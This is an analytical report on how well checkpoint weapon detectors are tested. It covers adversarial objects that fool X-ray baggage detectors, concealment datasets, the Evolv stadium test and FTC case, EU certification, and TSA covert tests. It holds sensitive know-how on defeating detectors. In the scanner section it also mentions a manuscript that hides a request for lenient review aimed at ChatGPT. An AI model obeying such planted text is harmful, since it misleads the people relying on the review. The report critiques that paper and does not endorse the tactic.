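HiXray contains everyday items such as laptops, phones and portable chargers, but no guns or knives. The attack had less effect on this dataset, cutting DOAM's mAP from 63.43 to 38.96, while the plain objects cut it to 54.23. The score for laptops barely fell, from 97.14 to 95.49. Liu and colleagues suspect that a laptop fills so much of the image that enough information remains for the detector to recognize it.

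### Transfer between detectors

When the team computed the objects against one of the other three detectors and tested them on DOAM, DOAM's mAP on OPIXray fell to between 39 and 55, compared with 68 with plain objects and 23 in the white-box test. An attacker who guesses wrong about the detector would still reduce its accuracy, but by less.

This result may not apply to commercial products. All four detectors use the same older network, VGG-16, to process the image before they look for objects in it, and in this test all four were trained on the same collection. The attack therefore transferred between closely related detectors. The team tested none of the newer designs that Cani and colleagues compared in 2025, and old camera patches lost most of their effect on newer detectors.

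The attack worked without knowledge of the exact weapon. Objects computed on HiXray, a dataset that contains no knives, still cut the mAP for knives on OPIXray to 29.40. In the physical test, objects computed for other items cut the mAP to 45.52, compared with 33.16 for objects computed for the items in the bag.

### Real objects in a real scanner

For the physical test, the team had the computed objects made and packed them in boxes with things borrowed from staff and students. They scanned the boxes with a commercial machine of a kind used at stations and airports, and collected 80 images with adversarial objects. They then ran the images through three detectors they had trained on earlier scans of four classes of knives and scissors. The table again gives mAP out of 100.

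| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| Same attack, digital | 30.28 | 27.18 | 29.56 |
| Physical, best position | 33.16 | 24.67 | 29.46 |
| Physical, after small shifts and turns | 50.97 | 57.38 | 51.38 |
| Physical, random position | 76.17 | 75.57 | 77.26 |

In the best position, the physical attack was about as strong as the digital one, whereas the car camouflage lost most of its effect outdoors. A plausible reason is that scanners work in far more controlled conditions than street cameras, with no weather or changing light and with bags passing the sensor at a fixed distance.

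The adversarial object's position mattered far more than the step from simulation to reality. DOAM recovered 18 points when the object was shifted and turned slightly, and 43 when it was placed at random. A bag's contents move when someone carries it or puts it on a belt, so the figure for the best position is an upper estimate of what an attacker could expect. The figure for random placement applies to an attacker who makes no effort to control the position.

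The physical test included no unoptimised objects, so it does not show how much of DOAM's 15-point drop at random positions came from the computed shape. In the digital test, plain objects alone lowered the same detector's score by 6 points, so ordinary clutter probably caused some of the loss in the scanner too.

The sample is also small. With 80 bags, even a simple alarm rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The team also reused the same few objects in many scans, so the scans are not fully independent.

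A larger set of scans from the same project is stronger evidence that the effect is real. The team packed 210 arrangements of items and scanned each one without adversarial objects and then at four rising levels of attack, for 1,050 scans in all. DOAM's mAP was 91.74 on the clean scans and 72.98, 50.10, 30.83 and 27.50 at the four levels. Because the team scanned the same arrangements each time, differences between bags can't explain the decline. Again, it would have been useful to also scan the bags with plain objects in place of the adversarial ones.

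### Wrong names and missed bags

Liu and colleagues mainly studied what they call an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the detector gives the item any label but the right one. All the classes in the physical test were knives and scissors, so labeling a folding knife as a utility knife would count as a success, even though the alarm would still sound at most checkpoints.

The untargeted attack also made the detector draw many false boxes with high confidence. These lower the mAP, but in real use a false box on a bag containing a knife would still send the bag to be searched. An attack that cuts the mAP by 50 points could therefore cause far fewer missed bags than one would expect from that drop, and might even draw attention to some bags.

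The team also tried a targeted attack, which aims to make the detector treat the item as background and draw no box, as somebody carrying a weapon would want. In the digital test on DOAM, this attack looks weaker by mAP, which it left at 38.82, compared with 23.05 for the untargeted attack. But it caused 28% more false negatives (1,632 compared with 1,274), which are items for which the detector produced no correct box with a confidence of at least 0.8.

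These counts are the closest the experiment comes to a miss rate, but the paper discusses them without a count for clean scans, and at a threshold as strict as 0.8 the detector may also miss many knives in untouched bags. Both counts would probably be smaller at a lower threshold. They are still useful for test design, because they show that a buyer who ranked these two attacks by mAP would prepare for the less dangerous one.

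### The limits of the experiment

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner but did not test its detection software, which they say the manufacturer keeps secret. They used their own Faster R-CNN instead. The experiment shows that the computed shapes keep their effect in a commercial scanner's images, which is necessary but not sufficient for an attack on the vendor's software. It therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that even commercial systems "can still be easily deceived".

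The researchers describe the physical tests as black-box because the attack didn't use the target detectors' internals. But they trained the targets themselves, and one had the same design as the model they used to compute the objects. An outsider facing an unknown product would know less about the target.

The tests included no guns. Knives are thin, and all four detectors scored worst on straight knives in the clean OPIXray scans, so results on knives may overstate the threat to gun detection, though nobody seems to have checked this.

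The figures also measure only the software's performance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would still find it hard to get past a checkpoint, because human inspectors help to check the bags. The experiment did not test whether a screener would notice a strangely shaped object in the image or take it for clutter. The team found that retraining with adversarial objects recovered part of the detectors' lost performance, and it informed two providers of X-ray inspection services and an airport user of the results.

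As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated *X-Adv* or published a later attack of this kind on a baggage detector, including detectors for computed tomography (CT). The nearest earlier work, a 2014 security analysis of a full-body X-ray scanner by Mowery and colleagues, did not target neural networks. So the evidence on adversarial objects in baggage comes from one team, which tested them on detectors it had trained itself.

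CT might be harder to attack, because it separates objects that overlap in a flat image and the attacker would have to find a shape that works in three dimensions. But CT also preserves an object's shape more faithfully, which could help the attacker. Without a test, we can't tell which effect matters more.

### Items hidden by ordinary means

Researchers can use several collections of scans to test detectors on items that people hid without any computation. PIDray is the most useful because it separates deliberately hidden items from easier ones. It has 47,677 scans with prohibited items, in 12 classes. In the comparison by Cani and colleagues described earlier, YOLOv8's mAP was 11.4 points lower on the hidden items than on the easy ones.

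The easy and hidden sets contain different bags, however, so part of the 11.4-point gap may come from other differences, such as which knives or guns are in each set. The paired scans in the X-Adv project avoid this problem, but nobody has published paired scans for ordinary concealment.

Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *STING-BEE*, went further in staging the concealment. They spent about 3,109 hours packing bags, scanning them with an airport scanner and labelling the scans. Their dataset, STCray, has 46,642 scans and 20 classes of threats, including guns, 3D-printed guns, knives and explosives. They followed a written protocol that varied the type of bag and the item's position and angle, and raised clutter in steps from minimal to heavy. The packers drew on known smuggling tactics, so the scans should be closer to a real attempt than scans of bags packed without trying to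 hide anything.

The STCray protocol fixed the concealment in advance, and nobody repacked a bag until the detector's alarm stopped, as a smuggler with access to a scanner might. STCray therefore represents an attacker who has experience but no feedback from the detector.

STCray's design also limits what tests on it can show. Its training and test scans follow the same protocol, so a model trained on STCray is tested on items hidden in similar ways to the thousands in its training data. Only 949 of the scans contain no threat, too few to say much about false alarms at a busy checkpoint, especially if some are needed for training. PIDray is better for measuring false alarms because it has 76,809 harmless scans.

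Velayudhan and colleagues also asked general-purpose chat models to describe the scans. In two examples they show, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to mention a blade and a 3D-printed gun, and LLaVA-NeXT mistook the baggage scans for medical scans. Two examples with models from 2023 and 2024 are very weak evidence about current models.

### When the scanner changes

A detector may also miss weapons, even without concealment or an adversarial object, because it was trained on images from a different scanner. Scanners differ in geometry, sensors and how they assign colours, and these differences can reduce a detector's accuracy even when the images look alike to a person.

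Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, used EDS, a collection of 14,219 scans in three subsets, to study the problem. Cani and colleagues say the subsets come from three different scanners. According to Heidari and colleagues, they also date from different periods, so the contents of the bags may differ too. Detectors trained on one subset and tested on another reached an average mAP of 40.19 over the six possible combinations, with a range of 30.94 to 46.09.

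Detection varied widely by item, with an average precision of 87.4 for laptops and 16.5 for knives. Adversarial objects also had little effect on laptop detection in the X-Adv tests. Large items with a distinctive outline seem to remain detectable under most kinds of disturbance, while thin blades remain detectable under few, and blades matter much more at a checkpoint.

Heidari and colleagues then adapted the detector to the new subset by training it on unlabeled scans from that subset. One copy of the network makes predictions on the scans, and a second copy learns to make the same predictions on more heavily altered versions of them. This raised the average mAP to 56.4 and the score for knives to 41.37. Five earlier adaptation methods had also brought the average above 50 but left knives between 14.8 and 18.2. A site that checked only the average would have concluded that any of these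 methods had largely solved the problem.

The figures for the earlier methods come from the 2022 paper that introduced EDS, so some of the improvement for knives may be due to newer training techniques rather than the adaptation. With ViTDet, a modern network, the average after adaptation was about 72.5, but the study doesn't report the same network's average without adaptation. It also gives no scores for a detector tested on the scanner it learned from, so it doesn't show how many points a detector loses when the scanner changes.

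Hossain and colleagues do report a baseline, and the losses were much smaller. They trained a detector on SIXray and tested it unchanged on two other collections. The mAP was 93.9 on SIXray, 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray. Recall fell from 87.9% to 84.0% and 79.8% respectively, which would mean the share of missed items rose from about 12% to 16% and 20%.

These numbers deserve little weight. HiXray contains no guns or knives, and the paper doesn't explain how a detector trained to find weapons could score 81.7 on portable chargers, cosmetics and laptops. The paper also lists DOAM's mAP on OPIXray as 85.4, while Liu and colleagues measured 74.02. The manuscript includes a request for only minor comments if a reviewer uploads it to ChatGPT. Until someone else reproduces the result, the EDS figures are the better guide to how a change of scanner can affect detection.

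### How the losses compare

The losses below are in points of mAP, and each row compares scores from the same detector. The table omits changes of scanner because the EDS study reports no score from before the change and the figures from Hossain and colleagues are doubtful.

| What changed | Detector | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objects added, digital | DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 6.2 |
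| Adversarial objects, digital | DOAM | 74.0 | 23.1 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial objects, physical, best position | DOAM | 91.4 | 33.2 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial objects, physical, random position | DOAM | 91.4 | 76.2 | 15.2 |
| Easy items replaced by hidden ones, PIDray | YOLOv8 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 11.4 |

The 58-point drop from the computed attack comes from a search for the position that hurts the detector most, while the 11-point drop from hiding an item is an average over many hidden items, some of them probably hidden badly. The about fivefold gap is therefore not a fair measure of how much more damaging the attack is. Nobody has run the same kind of search for ordinary concealment. Adversarial objects at random positions make a fairer comparison, because nobody selected the most harmful case there either, and they caused a 15-point drop. The two tests used different detectors, items and bags, so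 the remaining 4-point difference means very little.

Small differences between such studies are unreliable. Cani and colleagues warn that papers on the same public collection often split it differently or compute mAP differently. The two scores for DOAM on OPIXray, 74.0 and 85.4, differ by 11 points, which is as large as the whole effect of hiding the items in PIDray.

The mAP losses may also affect alarms differently. Part of the loss under the untargeted attack comes from wrong labels and false boxes, which can still lead to a bag being stopped. A mislabeled hidden knife also lowers mAP on PIDray, but nobody was trying to cause wrong labels there. It is quite possible that ordinary hiding causes more misses with no alarm, per point of mAP lost, than the untargeted attack does. Only a count of bags that raise no alarm could confirm this.

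For most sites, the effort an attack requires matters more than a difference of a few points. The computed attack required a trained detector, a simulation of the scanner and custom-made objects, and it lost most of its effect when the objects were in the wrong place. Hiding a knife among other items requires none of that preparation. A student with one attempt would almost certainly rely on ordinary hiding, and only a group that can rehearse on a similar scanner has much reason to consider the computed attack.

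## Announced tests of commercial products and official certification

The experiments described so far mostly used detectors that the researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. A buyer needs results for a particular product, and few are public. The best-documented case is a 2021 test of Evolv Express. The scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, yet it scored 2.84 out of 3 in the published report. European authorities run a laboratory testing scheme for baggage software but publish only which systems passed. Neither they nor their US counterparts appear to have said publicly whether their tests include anyone trying to defeat the detector.

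### The stadium test of Evolv Express

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, runs "operational exercises" in which practitioners watch a security product at work and score it from 0 to 3 on a list of criteria. NCS4 tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021 and published its report in March 2022. The scanner detected many types of gun every time, and its overall score was 2.84.

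An unpublished version ran to 52 pages. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that IPVM, a security-product research firm, received it by mistake through a public-records request. IPVM shared it with the BBC. In 2022, BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that this version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. The evaluators wrote that the scanner was "incapable of detecting every knife" at the sensitivity they observed, and recommended telling potential customers so.

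A miss rate of 42% in 24 walk-throughs means 10 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 61% (Wilson method). The test was too small to establish whether the scanner missed a quarter of such knives or more than half. But even the low end contradicts Evolv's claim at the time that it could detect all weapons.

The interval doesn't account for the uncertainty from the testers' choice of knives, which heavily affects the overall miss rate. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that the scanner never detected some of the knives. Suppose a scanner always detects one kind of knife and never detects another. In 24 walk-throughs, its miss rate would be 42% if testers carried the second kind 10 times and 58% if they carried it 14 times.

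IPVM reports an overall knife detection rate of 53%, and NBC Chicago reports 58%, which agrees with the BBC's figure for misses. No whole number of detections in 24 attempts gives 53% when rounded, so IPVM may have counted different attempts or averaged the rates for each kind of knife. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

The unpublished report also recorded a detection rate of 92% for one class of handgun. NBC Chicago mentions two misses, which would imply about 24 attempts and give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 27% for the miss rate. An evaluator noted that detection was 100% until the testers made the conditions harder. IPVM infers that the rate in the harder conditions was below 92%, which follows if the 92% covers both parts of the test. A buyer would want a separate rate for each part.

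According to IPVM, the testers ran the scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings, so the knife result comes from a setting that favours detection. They did not test large harmless items such as laptops and umbrellas, although laptops are a common cause of false alarms in schools. Schools therefore can't learn both the missed-weapon rate and the false-alarm rate at one setting from this test.

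### How the average hid the weak category

IPVM found that the public report merged eight assessments of different weapon categories into a single score of 2.7. If 2.7 is their average and large knives scored 1.3, the other seven categories averaged 2.9. Even a score of zero for knives would have lowered the merged score only to about 2.5, which still looks respectable.

The overall average hid the problem further. IPVM says knife detection carried no more weight in the average than a working indicator light or a lost-connection warning icon, both of which earned the scanner perfect scores. If there were 30 equally weighted criteria, raising the knife score from 1.3 to a perfect 3 would add less than 0.06 to the overall score.

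The test also set no detection rate that the scanner had to reach for knives. NCS4 usually sets one, according to IPVM, but here the only criterion was that Express "is capable of detecting" certain knives. A scanner that detects a knife once in ten attempts could arguably meet that criterion.

### Who paid, who set the criteria and who edited the report

Much of what is known about the report's origins comes from more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts that IPVM obtained. A draft agreement names Evolv as "sponsor" of the exercise at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The published report mentioned none of this, and Evolv promoted it as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

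IPVM says that Evolv also drafted the test criteria from an NCS4 template and delivered the final version the day before the test. When NCS4 thought the list of criteria was too short, one of its directors suggested that Evolv add features it often showed in demonstrations.

The report then went through at least 14 drafts. Evolv executives called several scores "a bit low" and used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the evaluators' critical comments from the version for publication. An executive also softened a warning about false alarms by changing "will" to "may" in the statement that certain harmless items will cause them. A score of 2.0 for one feature was also removed, and NCS4 marked the feature as observed but unrated. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

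Evolv replied that it had only commented and asked for clarification, and had never requested changes to scores. The marketing chief's email is hard to reconcile with the claim about scores. NCS4 said it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and had not edited individual ratings, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It said it had removed the 2.0 because the evaluators had given no feedback on that feature. IPVM objects that an early draft contained ratings from all three evaluators.

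NCS4 also said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". These statements undercut Evolv's advertising, whichever account of the editing is right.

Evolv defends having two versions mainly by arguing that publishing the details would show people how to get past the scanner. It offered the private report to customers and prospects who signed a confidentiality agreement. The argument is reasonable for withholding which knives the scanner missed, but much weaker for withholding the 1.3 for the whole category, which is of little use to an attacker but very useful to a school. The BBC published the category and the rate without naming the knives.

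### The claim about UK government testing

In a press release of 20 February 2024, Evolv listed Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the testers that had found Express highly effective. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the BBC then found that NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Evolv changed the wording to say that an independent company had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA standards. That company, Metrix NDT, confirmed that it had tested the scanner but said it had not validated it, because judging the results was outside its remit.

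A laboratory can follow an official test method correctly and find that a product performs badly. NPSA reserves the word "approved" for products that it has evaluated against a specific standard, given a performance rating and listed in its catalogue. Its test method for scanners that tell threats from harmless items appears to work differently. Thruvision, which makes another people-screening system, describes that method as not pass/fail in a company notice, *NPSA Testing Update* (2025), and adds that NPSA does not endorse products. A buyer who hears that a scanner "was tested to NPSA standards" should therefore ask for the results.

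### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The FTC's complaint of November 2024 also covered the NCS4 report. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supports the case and summarises its two counts. The first alleges that Evolv made false and unsubstantiated claims about the scanner, which failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity and raised many false alarms at higher settings. The second alleges that Evolv promoted the NCS4 report as independent without disclosing that it had helped to design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.

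The second count supports much of IPVM's account, though Ferguson doesn't mention a fee for the test itself in his summary. The FTC may have relied on some of the same documents, so the two accounts may not be independent.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to file the complaint and the settlement, according to the FTC. A federal court entered the order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That reading is generous, because the complaint alleges unreliable detection. The parties settled, so no court ruled on how well the scanner works, and the case adds no measured miss rate to the NCS4 figures.

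The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to base statements about detection, false alarms or test results on "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. It sets no minimum detection rate and does not require Evolv to publish the evidence, so a buyer still has to ask for it.

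The order also let some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, perhaps because they had seen the scanner in use before they paid. Another commissioner backed the complaint but argued, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), that the FTC had no legal power to create this right to cancel.

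In 2023, after the stadium test, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives, but warned that the scanner would still miss some and would raise more false alarms. There appears to be no public test of the current version as detailed as the 2021 one.

### What European certification requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) gives European airports two ways to check cabin bags that go through explosive detection systems. Either a screener views every image, or automated prohibited items detection (APID) software analyses the images and a screener resolves the alarms. If the software misses a knife, this rule doesn't require anyone to look at the image, so the software's miss rate matters far more than when a person checks every bag.

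The regulation requires APID software to detect prohibited items and raise an alarm. It provides for three standards, but their requirements are in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, whose text does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't look up the required detection rate, the permitted false-alarm rate or the items used in the test.

The public text is more demanding about explosives. The scanner must detect them regardless of their shape, position or orientation, and must raise an alarm if an item in the bag prevents detection. The regulation's short chapter on APID software has no equivalent clauses, but the unpublished decision may well contain them, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tests ignore concealment.

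The testing takes place under a programme of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes laboratory tests that test centres in several countries carry out using a common method. According to older slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a manufacturer requests a test, a test centre runs it, and a management group endorses the report before ECAC publishes the result. The US Transportation Security Administration joined the programme in June 2025.

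ECAC publishes only the configurations that meet a standard. Buyers can't see which systems failed, or whether a listed system failed before it passed. They can't compare two listed systems either, because the list contains no detection rates.

ECAC's list of 28 July 2026 has two developers of software for detecting prohibited items, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection (ECAC, 2026). Both developers' software meets standard 1, but each result applies only to particular scanners, trays and versions of the detection algorithm. ECAC listed one algorithm version for the Smiths system in April and two in July. A site should check that the version it runs is on the list, and check again after each update.

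A listing also does not mean that a product is certified, because ECAC says that its evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification", which remains the job of national authorities. The trade press has blurred this distinction, for example in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026). The distinction matters less in practice, since equipment that passes the evaluation becomes automatically eligible for EU approval.

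The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that vendors make great claims for such software, which have been difficult to verify independently. The study it summarises recommends that firearms trafficking experts help keep the tests up to date. A fixed set of test items becomes less representative as traffickers change what they send, even if they know nothing about the software.

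### US laboratories and standards for walk-through detectors

The Transportation Security Laboratory (TSL), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, tests detection systems for airports. Its certification criteria for weapon detection software do not appear to be public. In an undated request for information, the TSL asked companies for ways to find weaknesses in machine-learning detectors, including "adversarial techniques that may be used to elicit incorrect responses". The request shows that TSL staff have considered computed attacks, but it doesn't show that the laboratory went on to test any product this way.

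The National Institute of Justice's NIJ-0601.02 is the best-known US standard for walk-through metal detectors. IPVM describes it as widely used and says it includes standard test objects representing guns and knives. Fixed objects allow a fair comparison between two machines, or between one machine's current and earlier results, but they don't simulate a person looking for an object that the machine misses. ECAC also tests walk-through detectors, with the same limits on what it publishes.

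The table sums up what is public about each scheme.

| Scheme | What it covers | What is public | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and ECAC standards for APID software | Prohibited items in airport baggage | General duty to detect; list of passing configurations | Not public |
| TSL testing | Threat detection systems for US transport | A request for information on adversarial techniques | Not public |
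| NIJ-0601.02 | Walk-through metal detectors | The standard and its test objects | Apparently not tested |
| ECAC testing of walk-through detectors | Metal detectors at airports | List of passing configurations | Not public |
| NPSA test method | Scanners that screen people | Not pass/fail, according to Thruvision | Not public |

Buyers have a poor basis for choosing a detector when test details are not public, but there is a good reason to keep the test items secret, since a published list would show attackers what the tests leave out. Authorities could still state, without helping anyone get past a checkpoint, whether testers may change their approach after seeing the detector's response and how much a system's miss rate rises when they do.

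### What an announced test can show

An announced test measures performance on a known set of weapons under known conditions. That is enough to compare products, check that an update hasn't made a detector worse, or find a category of weapon it detects poorly. The NCS4 exercise found such a category in only 24 walk-throughs, but readers of the public report missed it because of how the parties reported the result.

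What such a test can't measure is the miss rate against somebody who adapts. Suppose that a test covers several kinds of weapon, that kind *i* has a miss rate *m*ᵢ, and that it makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the presentations. The test then estimates the average on the left, while an attacker who has learned the detector's weaknesses and can choose freely among these weapons faces the figure on the right:

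$$M_{\text{test}} = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad M_{\text{adaptive}} = \max_i m_i$$

In the stadium test, the scanner missed large knives 42% of the time on average, but it missed some kinds every time. Each kind was tested only a few times, so the true miss rate for those knives may be below 100%. Even so, a school that planned around 42% would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who knew which knives to choose. The average is a better guide to the risk from a student who brings whatever knife is at hand, provided that the test knives resemble those that students carry.

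The rate in real use may also exceed the highest rate in a test, because the test covers only the weapons and conditions that the testers thought to include, and an attacker may find others. Testers can look for these by working as an attacker would, changing the attempt after each alarm and recording how many attempts it takes to get through. Official laboratories may do this in private, but nothing they have published shows it.

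Announced tests also make the vendor and guards look better than they would on an ordinary day. The vendor can make sure that the scanner is in good order and suitably set, and guards who know that testers are coming will probably take each alarm more seriously.

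## Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In a covert test, testers pose as passengers and try to carry a prohibited item through a working checkpoint without the staff knowing about the test. In the best-known case, undercover auditors in the United States reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. That figure, leaked from a classified report, is not the miss rate of any detector, because it includes mock explosives as well as weapons and combines failures of equipment, staff and procedure. Later reviews are more useful to checkpoint managers because they explain why officers recognised some of the tests and why weaknesses that testers found could remain unfixed for years. All of this evidence is American and may not apply to countries with different equipment, training and rules.

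### From the queue to the debriefing

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), oversees screening at about 440 airports. The most detailed public account of its covert tests is *Aviation Security* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff watched 26 tests at five airports.

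Before a test, TSA staff write a scenario that specifies the test's purpose, the item and how the tester will present it. They tell the airport's security director and the local police that testing is about to start. The tester queues like any other passenger, shows identification, walks through a metal detector or body scanner, and sends a bag through the X-ray machine. If a machine raises an alarm, officers are supposed to search the person or the bag. The test counts as a detection only if the officers recognise the item and keep it out of the departure area. Afterwards the testers discuss the result with the officers and their supervisors. By law, an officer who fails may not do that task again until they complete remedial training.

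A test of this kind combines at least two error rates. Suppose that officers search only after an alarm, that the detector has a miss rate *m*, and that officers overlook the item in a share *h* of their searches. The share of attempts that get through is then:

$$M = m + (1 - m)\,h$$

A covert test that records only whether items get through cannot distinguish a weak detector from poor searches. If the detector misses 10% of items and the officers overlook 40% of the rest, 46% get through. The total is the same if the detector misses 40% and the officers overlook 10% of the rest, but the first checkpoint needs better searches and the second needs a better detector.

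At real checkpoints, officers also read the X-ray images of cabin bags. In one of the 2015 tests, a metal detector sounded, but the officer who then searched the tester did not find the item. The auditors counted that as a failure.

The combined rate is still the right measure of how well the checkpoint protects an aircraft, because an attacker has to get past every part of it, but it is a poor guide to which part to repair or replace.

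### The leaked results of 2015 and 2017

The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, ran the 2015 tests. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported the 67 failures for ABC News, citing officials who had been briefed on the results. John Roth, the inspector general at the time, could not discuss the numbers in public. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, a statement to a House committee, called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error, and that auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". ABC News reported that the tests covered dozens of airports, but Roth said there were eight.

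The checkpoints failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 99%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. But the interval applies only to the kinds of attempt the auditors made, and the public doesn't know how they chose them. A checkpoint that stops nine out of ten ordinary attempts could still fail 67 of 70 tests if the auditors used only methods they expected to work.

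The leaked figure also can't be used as a failure rate for weapons, because ABC News mentions mock explosives and banned weapons but doesn't say how many tests used each. If ten of the 70 tests used guns, for example, the failure rate for guns would be 70% if all three items that officers stopped were guns, and 100% if none were.

Roth added that the results were consistent across every airport. That was almost inevitable if the leaked count is right, because with only three detections in total, at least five of the eight airports stopped nothing. The tests could not have shown small differences between airports.

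TSA has sometimes attributed bad results to the testers' skill. In 2013 its administrator, John Pistole, called the agency's own red team "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. That defence doesn't fit the 2015 tests well, since Roth said the auditors who carried them out had no special knowledge or training. But he did not say who designed the scenarios, and an untrained tester can still follow an expert's plan.

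By June 2016, TSA had taken or planned 22 major corrective actions (Roth, 2016). Checkpoints failed more than half of the next round of tests, in 2017, according to one unnamed source cited in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source told ABC News, "You are in the ballpark." DHS confirmed only that the inspector general had found weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures, and had made eight recommendations.

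The source called this an improvement on 2015, and it may have been. But the number of tests is unknown, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval, and easier scenarios could equally explain the drop in the failure rate from 96% to about 80%. The auditors would have had to repeat the same scenarios to show that screening had improved, and there is no public sign that they did.

### When officers know that a test is under way

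TSA tests its own checkpoints far more often than the inspector general does. GAO analysed about 12,000 of TSA's tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Staff at each airport ran some tests with locally recruited testers, and travelling teams organised by headquarters ran others. Both groups used the same scenarios, so the detection rates in their tests should have been similar.

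At checkpoints, officers caught fewer items when the travelling teams did the testing. This was true in all three six-month periods that GAO examined, and the gap was larger than TSA's rules allowed. For checked baggage, the two detection rates agreed well enough. A plausible reason is that officers who screen checked bags don't meet the tester.

TSA had already seen this problem in 2015, when a contractor repeated the local tests at 40 airports and officers did worse than they had with local testers. In *How Not to Red Team*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko quotes GAO's 2016 finding that officials at seven of ten airports said they struggled to find testers who would remain anonymous. Some used new employees, National Guard members or FBI staff. Zenko adds that a tester who feels a professional bond with the officers may unintentionally give the test away.

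TSA responded by forbidding airports to use testers recruited from the airport being tested. GAO still saw tests that were not truly covert. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as he routinely did. At another, an officer told GAO that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Officers passed every locally run test that GAO watched but failed many tests run by the travelling teams.

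Running more tests narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this kind of error. Even so, TSA reported the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well its officers performed.

The local tests also varied in difficulty. About 80 teams built their own test items from written instructions and bought some of the parts themselves, so an airport with a high detection rate may have had good officers or an item that was easy to spot.

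The records of why officers failed were unreliable too. Testers had to assign each failure to one of three causes: the officer did not know the procedure, carried it out badly, or did not treat it as important enough. In most of the failures that GAO observed, the testers chose the same cause, and they said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. All three causes concern the officer, and none covers a machine failing to raise an alarm when it should have, so these data cannot show how often a detector was at fault.

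### How testers choose what to try

At the time of GAO's review, two TSA offices ran covert tests. Security Operations was responsible for the local and travelling teams, and the Inspection office ran a smaller programme. The table compares the locally run tests with Inspection's.

| | Local tests for Security Operations | Tests by Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What they assess | Whether officers follow procedure | Officers, procedures and equipment |
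| Choice of scenarios | Mostly the professional judgment of headquarters staff | Current intelligence and risk assessments |
| Test items | Built by each airport's team | Built by specialists and packed the same way every time |
| Secrecy | Local testers, sometimes with a known official present | Director told just before the start; checkpoints tested simultaneously |
| Repeat visits | Regular tests at the same airports | No return within a set period |

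Inspection's team leaves an airport after the first round because once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably stop officers at other checkpoints from finding out. Its statisticians choose airports at random within size categories so that the results apply beyond the airports tested. They also decide before testing which results to exclude, such as those from an officer who has already faced the same item, so that the team can't discard inconvenient results afterwards.

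Inspection ran 280 tests of one explosives scenario. With that many independent tests, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The results remain classified, but government readers know which scenario they describe, which makes them a sounder basis for decisions than a single rate from a mixture of scenarios.

Security Operations, by contrast, based its scenarios mainly on its officials' knowledge of which steps officers tend to overlook, without working with intelligence agencies. The officials told GAO that they wanted to cover the whole range of screening procedures. Of the 30 scenarios they tested in fiscal year 2017, one used an expedited lane for passengers whom TSA considers low-risk, while TSA's risk assessment for 2016 contained 20 attack scenarios involving such lanes.

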